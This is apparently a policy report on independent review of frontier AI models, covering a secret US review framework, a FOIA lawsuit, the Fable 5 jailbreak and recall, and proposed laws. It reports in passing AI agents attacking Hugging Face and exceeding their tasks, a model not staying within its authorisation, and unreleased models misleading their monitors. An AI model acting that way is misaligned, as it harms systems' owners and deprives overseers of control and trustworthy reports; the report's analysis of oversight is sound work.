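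Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying the document is still evolving, The Daily Signal reports. They could still publish it and date each version. Agencies routinely publish drafts, and since this document is complete enough for companies to agree to, others should be able to criticise it.

A more practical objection is that many outside groups lack security clearances and the capacity to do this work. The government grants clearances, so it can remove the first obstacle itself. CAISSI is short of capacity too. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has lost staff, has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. METR's donors committed about seven times that $10 million in six months, though they may pay it over several years. The NSA is far larger than CAISSI, so CAISSI's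 troubles don't show that the government is unable to run a cyber benchmark. They are more worrying for biological and chemical risks, which the NSA's benchmark does not cover.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Outsiders can account for the router error in the Zero Energy test because UK AISI disclosed it. If the NSA made a similar mistake, a model might wrongly go undesignated, and only people with clearances could find out why.

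### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy proposed that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about the review, but the public can answer only a small part of each.

| Question | What the public knows | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Axios' sources describe closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks | Published categories of capability and a standard of evidence |
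| How long can the review last? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | A fixed maximum, after which the developer may release unless the government invokes a specific legal power |
| Who gets early access? | Apparently organisations on developers' customer lists | Published criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | Nothing | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
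| What will the public learn, and when? | No published commitment | Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction |

The rule on time limits is the most debatable. If release is the default, an understaffed reviewer could let a dangerous model through by running out of time. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's code of practice, so an ordinary review could finish in time but a difficult one might not. But a developer in a voluntary programme can release its model anyway, so De Mooy's rule would mainly force the government to say which law it is using when it wants to stop a release.

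She also wants each review to end in one of a few set decisions, such as "proceed", "proceed with conditions" or "limited deployment", with written reasons. This may be her most useful proposal for public-interest reviewers, who currently can't tell whether the NSA has examined a model. If the NSA let a model proceed and a non-profit evaluator then found that it could attack a defended network, outsiders could ask what the NSA had missed.

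She points out that her questions would leave one gap. The review examines models one at a time, but some dangers arise when many AI agents work together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, and testing one agent alone would probably not have revealed how they cooperated.

### The coalition letter and the lawsuit

In a September letter, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarises their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest AI companies, because they have read the rules and smaller and open-source developers mostly have not. The framework excludes open models, which weakens this argument a little because their developers have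 no procedure to follow for now. But those developers also have no way to prepare in case the administration changes its mind. The letter doesn't appear to have changed the White House's position.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says that frontier models should undergo rigorous safety and security tests.

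Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) also points out that after the Hugging Face attack, independent evaluators couldn't know whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure. They may therefore duplicate its work or leave a gap that everyone assumes someone else has covered. The complaint goes too far in suggesting that secrecy "inhibits" their safety work in general, since METR and Redwood investigated the attack within weeks without seeing the framework. But organisations that can run only a few tests do risk wasting effort.

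In September the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework itself, the documents naming trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with the group in September. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records (60 pages) and maintained that it could not reasonably release any part of them. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government cites a draft executive order from May as its legal authority, and that draft is also secret.

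The government invoked the national security exemption, which protects only information that officials have properly classified. In August, however, a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by saying that the government doesn't "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. A court could ask whether someone has classified the document since then or the official was speaking loosely.

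The government also relied on an exemption that protects advice and internal deliberation. This exemption fits the draft order much better than a finished framework that officials have already explained to companies. The exemption for confidential business information is more convincing for the names of trusted partners, because a list would reveal a developer's customers, but it would not justify hiding the criteria for choosing those partners.

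No court appears to have ruled on these claims by early December. A complete victory would show whether the framework gives independent evaluators any role, but it would leave De Mooy's first question partly unanswered because Protect Democracy has not asked for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

Outside groups have one official way to give input. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced on 4 October, is to consult public interest groups and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The consultation could let civil society comment on policy, but it does not give these groups access to models or to the NSA's results.

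### Federally funded centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed adding third-party assessors while keeping the benchmark classified. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch an error. FAS wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as the assessors. Non-profits and universities run these centres largely for government sponsors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

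The centres are a good answer to the objection about clearances and capacity because they already have secure buildings, suitable staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. FAS acknowledges that another stage of assessment would take time and resources.

The centres are independent of developers but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay them, and the government would control what they could publish. An engineer at Lincoln Laboratory might well tell the NSA that its benchmark is flawed, but if the NSA ignored her, she would be in a much weaker position to tell the public. The proposal would probably make the government's decisions more accurate, but it would do little to make the government accountable for them.

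FAS also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function each would perform. This could do more for public-interest reviewers, because an evaluator could qualify without being anyone's customer if testing a model's safeguards counted as a function. The order describes the partners' purpose broadly enough to allow this, since finding a weakness before release plausibly promotes "secure innovation". If NIST wrote the criteria only for companies that run infrastructure, evaluators would still be excluded, but they could see why and argue for a change.

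### Whether a cleared expert could warn the public

Suppose the NSA gave a think-tank researcher a clearance and showed her its test results. She could point out errors and weak assumptions before the government decided. If officials ignored her, she would have limited options, because people who receive a US clearance sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose classified information, and many must submit later writing on related subjects for official review. The order also requires nondisclosure terms to protect the developer, so she could owe the company confidentiality too.

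She could still take her concern to an inspector general or to members of Congress who are entitled to hear it. They could question officials in private and perhaps press for a delay. This works only if someone in Congress pays attention, and Congress had not seen the framework's rules by September, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. It also wouldn't help a hospital decide whether to prepare for a wave of attacks.

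The clearance might even stop her from discussing conclusions she had reached from public sources. If she wanted to dispute a system card's conclusion, which she could have done freely before, she might have to show that her criticism did not draw on the classified results and wait for permission to publish it. A think tank that accepts clearances should therefore keep some of its experts out of the classified work, much as METR separates the team it has embedded at Anthropic from its other staff.

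The false story that AI had hacked the NSA showed that leaks are a poor substitute for an official warning. A short, accurate statement from someone who had seen the evidence would have been far more useful.

The government could allow such statements by agreeing on their form before each review begins. A cleared assessor could choose from a few fixed sentences saying, for example, that she agrees with the decision, disagrees with it, or didn't see enough to judge. None of these would reveal a test question or a software flaw. Readers would not learn her reasons, so they could judge the statement only by her reputation. Even so, public disagreement from a respected expert would give Congress a reason to ask for the classified explanation and customers a reason to be careful with the model.

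## How a warning changes a release decision

A reviewer who finds something alarming in a model must decide whom to tell. Someone with a security clearance may be able to tell only an inspector general or Congress, but most public-interest reviewers can choose among the developer, a government tester, officials, legislators and journalists. Their choice affects how soon anyone responds and how much of the response the public can see.

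### Where a warning can go

| Route | Who responds | How fast | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately to the developer | The developer's own staff, if they think the finding is serious | The developer decides, unless a contract sets a deadline | Usually nothing, unless one side publishes |
| Into a system card | The developer, which writes the card | Before release, if the tester finishes in time | The finding in the developer's words, and sometimes the fix |
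| To a government tester | CAISI or UK AISI, which can tell the developer and other agencies | No public deadline | The results the agency chooses to publish |
| To officials or legislators | Nobody has to, but officials can use legal powers and legislators can hold hearings | About a day in the Fable 5 case, much longer for a new law | The decision, but often not the evidence |
| To the press | Nobody has to, but companies often comment | Often the same day | The company's statement |

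A private report is usually the right first step because the developer can fix the fault before attackers hear about it, but the company then judges a complaint about its own product. Anthropic made this route more formal in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws, and promises a team that will watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company will start putting protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity, and it sets no deadline for the rest. It also promises to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks, but Anthropic decides which ones are significant.

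Developers usually publish a system card when they release the model, so readers see its warnings too late to influence the release. The tester may have some influence beforehand, because a developer would rather report that it fixed a fault than that it ignored one.

A report to CAISI could have more effect than CAISI's voluntary agreements suggest. Those agreements give it no power to stop a release, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls exports. In June the department used its export powers against Anthropic, although the warning came through the Treasury and the White House.

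### What developers promise to do with outside findings

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy and shows some outside reviewers the passages it removes from the public version. In *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Mythos Preview, it promises to ask every reviewer whether the redactions are appropriate. This is useful because Anthropic removes text for commercial reasons as well as for safety, and a reader of the public version can't tell whether a gap hides a trade secret or a weak argument. But under this promise Anthropic can still keep a redaction that a reviewer objects to, and reviewers gain no power to delay a model's release.

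The same report shows why a second opinion matters. Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. An outside reviewer might set that threshold at a different level of capability. However, Anthropic published the report on the day it announced the model, which its staff had been using since February, so a reviewer's criticism could do more to change the next release decision than this one.

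Other companies' policies offer outsiders even less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so unreasonable criteria can't fully explain the low scores.

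Someone with a warning would run into several of the weaknesses found in companies' policies. Most policies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. An outsider who reports a danger and gets no pause will therefore struggle to show that the company broke a promise. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, although an outside warning is most valuable when it concerns something the company hasn't thought of. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, so at many companies the policy doesn't help an outsider work out who should receive the warning.

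The scores call for some caution. The researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, took their criteria from an earlier paper led by one of them, Siméon Campos. They scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic has also revised its policy since December 2025. The finding about discretionary wording depends less on the choice of criteria than the percentages do.

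Wording has begun to matter legally, too. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic's most recent funding round before the Fable 5 dispute raised $65 billion, 65,000 times the maximum fine. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

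### Fable 5's nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed EO 14409. By then, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government had not objected.

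Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

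Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that those five had also found a workaround. Anthropic, however, understood that the government had seen only one potential jailbreak. The public record doesn't show whether officials had six findings or just one, with the other five companies calling out of concern.

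The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said it was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

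The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model, even inside the United States. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

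Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that applying that standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases, because no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks. But it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

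Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot, could do everything Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Unnamed officials maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous capabilities, but they offered no technical detail in public. Anthropic's case is better supported, since it named the models it compared and others can repeat the comparison. But a capability can be dangerous even if other models share it, and the comparison could equally mean that several products need better safeguards, which was roughly Jassy's point to Bessent.

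### The security professionals' letter

On Sunday, 14 June, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories that evening, and SC Media soon counted 126. The signatories argued that the recall would hurt defenders more than attackers, because security teams need the best models to find flaws before someone exploits them. They also argued that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at hacking. They asked for AI rules based on scientific evidence and written through a democratic process. According to Defense One (2026), they wanted companies to have "appropriate time" to fix a problem before the government enforces those rules.

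The letter had critics even among opponents of the directive. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who wanted the controls lifted, complained that some signatories who had earlier presented Mythos as a threat were now playing down its abilities. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security startup, pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway because Anthropic restricted it to selected partners. His point is fair for Mythos 5 but weaker for Fable 5, which had been on general sale. The signatories included at least 21 chief executives and 26 current or former heads of security, many of whom stood to benefit from using the model. They were also well placed to judge whether the finding was routine.

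The letter didn't bring a quick reversal. Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington for talks, but these had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the government forced the recall.

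According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Several news outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition. The Next Web treats that explanation as analysis, since officials haven't given it as their reason. The letter may have made it easier for the administration to settle, but the new classifier and Anthropic's commitments are the best-documented causes.

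### Why Amazon's call worked

Anthropic and the government received the same warning within days of each other. Anthropic considered it minor and kept the model on sale. The government forced the model offline about a day after Jassy, the head of a very large company, repeated the warning to Bessent, a cabinet secretary. That conversation, rather than the strength of the evidence, turned a private bug report into a recall. Anthropic might have fixed the problem on its own with another week.

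A public-interest reviewer has few of Amazon's advantages. Jassy already had a call scheduled with the White House. Amazon hosts software for government agencies, and a company spokesperson said governments often ask for its advice on security risks. Amazon had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so officials had little reason to suspect it of wanting to damage the company. Sacks called the source of the warning a highly credible, trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. A non-profit evaluator with the same finding would probably have told Anthropic and perhaps CAISI, and reports to them had not led to a recall before.

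Officials were also ready to act before Jassy called. In the spring, Anthropic showed the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and the administration approved it. Officials then learned of about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relays a Washington Post report that this angered officials so much that Amazon's finding was only the final trigger. Herrera and Nolan add that, according to the same report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, as the newspaper disclosed, so its account, which makes Amazon's role look smaller, deserves some caution.

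FOX Business also reports that officials had told Anthropic this release would be the first test case for EO 14409. The call was therefore the immediate trigger, but it might have had much less effect if the government had trusted Anthropic more. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the bar set by Mythos, which could also explain why the government restricted only Anthropic even though Jassy had raised concerns about all the companies.

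### The May letter and the June order

On 11 May 2026, a month before the recall, Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked the administration for a more orderly way to stop a dangerous model. According to CNA, the group wanted officials to test new frontier models for cyberattack and weapons capabilities before release, and to refuse government contracts to companies whose models failed. Under the proposal, CAISI would lead work on mandatory requirements, and Congress would create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. The rules would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

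The letter may not have prompted EO 14409, which Trump signed 22 days later. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the order's approach. That puts the start of the work around 21 April, about three weeks before the letter. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April had already given officials a strong reason to act.

The order also departs from most of what the group requested. It is voluntary, it gives the main role to the NSA instead of CAISI, its benchmark covers only hacking, and it doesn't make contracts depend on the result. The order and the letter mainly share the idea that the government should test models before release, which CAISI was already doing. The letter may have made a voluntary scheme look moderate by comparison, but there is no public evidence for that. Drafts of the order from before and after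 11 May could show whether the letter led to any changes in wording, but the government is withholding the May draft.

The Fable 5 recall showed that the administration was willing to be much more forceful than its order suggested. Anthropic learned what the government required only after its product was on sale, whereas under the group's proposal a company would at least have known before release that it had to pass a review.

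### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra has a clearer cause. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the model's planned October release after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation. OpenAI had the test results and the power to act on them, so no outsider had to persuade it that the results mattered.

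The decision followed months of outside pressure, including METR and Redwood's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for slower progress in AI. METR and Redwood's report described agents going far beyond their tasks, a problem closely related to the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. The report plausibly led OpenAI to test for such behaviour more carefully or tolerate less of it, but OpenAI knew about the attack before it invited the investigators and might have drawn the same lesson alone. Showing that outside reviewers influenced the decision would require OpenAI's release criteria from before and after the report.

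Outside scientists could comment only once the decision was public. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed it in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said outsiders need a way to find out how companies make these decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the released information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. An outsider can't tell from it whether OpenAI stopped a serious danger or was very cautious about a minor one.

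Barez also said that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may not remove the fault, so developers need evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. By December, UK AISI had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Reviewers should ask whether that version stays within its authority on tests OpenAI did not use to fix the fault.

### The November staff warnings

On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic considered unreleased models too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, they described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that some insiders thought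 the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

These employees' warning is worth hearing because they know things that almost no outside reviewer can know. But anonymous accounts rarely include enough detail for readers to check them, and two dozen sources are far too few to show what most employees think. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, some worried that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. If employees can't persuade their managers, the press may be their only remaining option, especially after OpenAI's October dismissals made it riskier to talk to outside assessors.

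In reply to the article, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. These steps came before the article the companies were answering, so it can't have caused them, but the same concerns raised internally might have. Neither company said in its reply that it would stop a particular release.

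IBTimes UK also reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price for the first time that day, in premarket trading. This is weak evidence that the article affected investors, since share prices fall for many reasons. Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to delay action until the next year. Their statements did not oblige either company to do anything, but a hearing would help if it brought out specific incidents that a technical reviewer could check.

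The warnings also give reason to doubt that withholding a model is the safe choice. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". By that reasoning, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from the risks of a release but left open how risky it was to use the model inside OpenAI.

### The cost of false alarms

People who worry about dangerous models tend to think about the warnings that companies ignore. Ignoring a warning can lead to serious harm. If someone at OpenAI had taken the agents' first message boards seriously in May, they might have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face.

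False alarms also cause harm. The recall took Fable 5 away from its users for nineteen days, including security teams that were using it to repair software. Noelle Murata, chief operating officer of the security company Xcape, told ClearanceJobs that businesses should now prepare for a model to disappear without warning. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless to make sure it catches the dangerous ones. When it tightens a safeguard after a weak warning, it blocks more harmless requests until it can refine the safeguard.

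If officials may respond to a narrow finding with a recall, a developer has a reason to let fewer people test its models. A careful researcher may also hesitate to report a small fault, because she can't control what happens once someone passes it on. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched".

A simple rule helps to compare the two kinds of mistake. A response is worth making if:

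chance that the warning is right × harm the response would prevent > cost of the response

Suppose a recall does 1 unit of harm and prevents 50 units if the warning is right. Officials should then recall the model if they think the warning has more than a 2% chance of being right. But if other products already give attackers the same help, recalling one model might prevent only 2 units, and officials should want at least a 50% chance. This is the strongest version of Anthropic's objection. By the same reasoning, a less disruptive response, such as adjusting a filter, can make sense on much weaker evidence than a recall.

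Rare dangers produce many false alarms even when skilled people sort the warnings. Suppose a developer receives 200 jailbreak reports a year, four of them serious. If its staff flag 90% of the serious reports and 5% of the others, they will flag on average 3.6 serious reports and 9.8 minor ones, so only about 27% of the flagged reports would be serious. A 27% chance of serious danger easily justifies an urgent investigation, but if the government answered each of those 13 or so reports with a nineteen-day recall, the model would be offline for about 250 days a year.

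The response should therefore depend on the finding's severity. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. These are sensible criteria, and agreeing on them before the next dispute would make it harder for either side to change its standards to suit its position. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two criteria, but a developer has an interest in low scores for its own products.

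Anthropic has invited "other industry partners and model providers" to help write the scale. It should also invite people who neither sell models nor depend on them, since the scale will influence whose warnings count. Public-interest reviewers could already use the first criterion in their own reports by running the same test on models now on sale. In June, Anthropic's detailed comparison with other models became public only on the day the controls ended. If officials had received such a comparison along with Amazon's warning, then before ordering a recall they could have judged how much harm it would prevent.

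## Whether outside review should be required by law

Almost every outside review described so far happened because a developer agreed to it. A law could take that choice away. The argument for one has four premises:

1. Developers choose who reviews their models, and on what terms.
2. They have reasons to limit bad news.
3. Competent outsiders can find serious faults that developers miss.
4. Finding those faults is worth the cost and the delay.

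Even if all four are true, a badly written law could leave developers in charge of their own reviews and give the public false confidence.

### Who picks the reviewer, and who hears the bad news

Developers choose their reviewers, but that doesn't always make the review weak. Anthropic let METR publish without approval, though no law required it. Developers and evaluators are also still learning which arrangements work, and a law written too early could make poor ones permanent. But METR has much narrower terms at OpenAI, and either company could end its arrangement after a harsh report. A legal minimum would give reviewers some protection without stopping a developer from offering more.

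However, a law may still leave developers much of the choice over who reviews them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". Each developer would choose its own, much as companies choose the accountants who audit them.

The premise about bad news also needs some qualification, because a developer has good reason to find a fault before release, when it would do less harm to the company. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. But a company that wants to know about a fault may not want its customers and investors to know. After the summer's review of its monitoring system, OpenAI got the full report and the public got a summary. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same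 time, so the developer couldn't soften the government's copy first.

Companies can also miss bad news because they are in a hurry. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), said in Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation* that developers make decisions about new technology very quickly, which seldom leaves enough time to ask whether they have dealt with the risks. She wants to change their incentives so that they have more time for safety testing. A compulsory review period would give every company some of that time, so none would fall behind by being careful.

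### Scarce expertise, false alarms and delay

Outsiders have found things that developers missed, as Amazon did with Fable 5's safeguards and METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's monitoring. But few organisations can do this work, and a law could create more demand than they can meet. Computing power is also scarce. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to tokens and AI chips can do the research needed to hold developers accountable.

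A rough estimate suggests that the shortage of reviewers is serious but manageable. Suppose eight companies each needed two reports a year, and each report took six people four months, as Apollo's assignment at OpenAI did. The reports would take 384 months of work a year, or 32 people working full-time. Reviewing a company's whole safety programme could easily take several times as many people, and AI companies are competing to hire the same people.

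Money is a smaller problem for the companies. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier only for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year. Brundage and colleagues put the lower end of their estimate for an audit at their second level of assurance at $1 million. Two audits at that price would cost about 0.06% of $3.3 billion.

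The number of false alarms depends partly on how the law treats reviewers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. None of the bill's grounds for revoking a licence covers raising too many alarms, so a cautious verifier could protect itself by recommending every fix it could think of. But the verifier would also have a reason to keep quiet, because the developer picks it and could replace it, and nobody knows which incentive would be stronger.

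Delay matters most to defenders, and how much delay a review causes depends on when it starts. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced the model. A 30-day review starting that day would have finished before the announcement, and a 60-day review would have delayed it by 18 days. The reviewers would still have had to repeat their most important tests on the final version. In that case, the time people needed to check the model's findings held defenders back more than lack of access did.

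Delaying a model that only matches others already on sale would be harder to justify, because attackers could use the existing models while defenders waited for the new one. This is a good reason to limit compulsory review to models that are clearly more capable than those available, but it does little to justify exempting the more capable models too.

Without a law, the government can still intervene informally, as it did with Anthropic in June. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Companies that oppose compulsory review should weigh it against the possibility of another Friday afternoon letter from the government. Some legal requirement seems justified for the most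 capable new models.

### How the rules compare

The main rules and proposals differ most in who can stop a release.

| Rule | Who reviews | When | Access | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators the developer appoints, with exceptions | Mainly before release | Enough access, information and time for a proper test | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
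| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A licensed verifier the developer hires | At least every six months | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The NSA | Up to 30 days before release, plus a possible 30 more | The model, and information on training, safety tests and release plans | In most cases the NSA, unless the government misses its deadline |
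| White House Accord (voluntary) | An external auditor the company hires | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Left to each company | The company |

The EU Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to test their riskiest models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible when evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help increase the supply.

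The FRONTIER Act would review companies more than individual releases. A developer could release a new model between two six-monthly reports without waiting for its verifier. The verifier would have to issue an extra report within seven days if it decided that new information had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, and the government could order an extra assessment at any time. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so the first compulsory engagement could begin about 18 months after the bill became law. For comparison, Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026.

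The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a verifier found that such a risk was imminent, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

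The bill's procedure would be the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the government would have had to state its grounds for taking Fable 5 offline and, unless the danger was too urgent, give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Officials might still have used export controls by giving a different reason. But a narrow jailbreak would probably not have met the bill's standard, and Anthropic could have challenged the order.

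The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to compulsory pre-release review. It covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. MeriTalk reports that a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government didn't finish in time. This deadline is similar to the time limit De Mooy proposed and carries the same risk. Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier version of the idea, in which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to do the testing.

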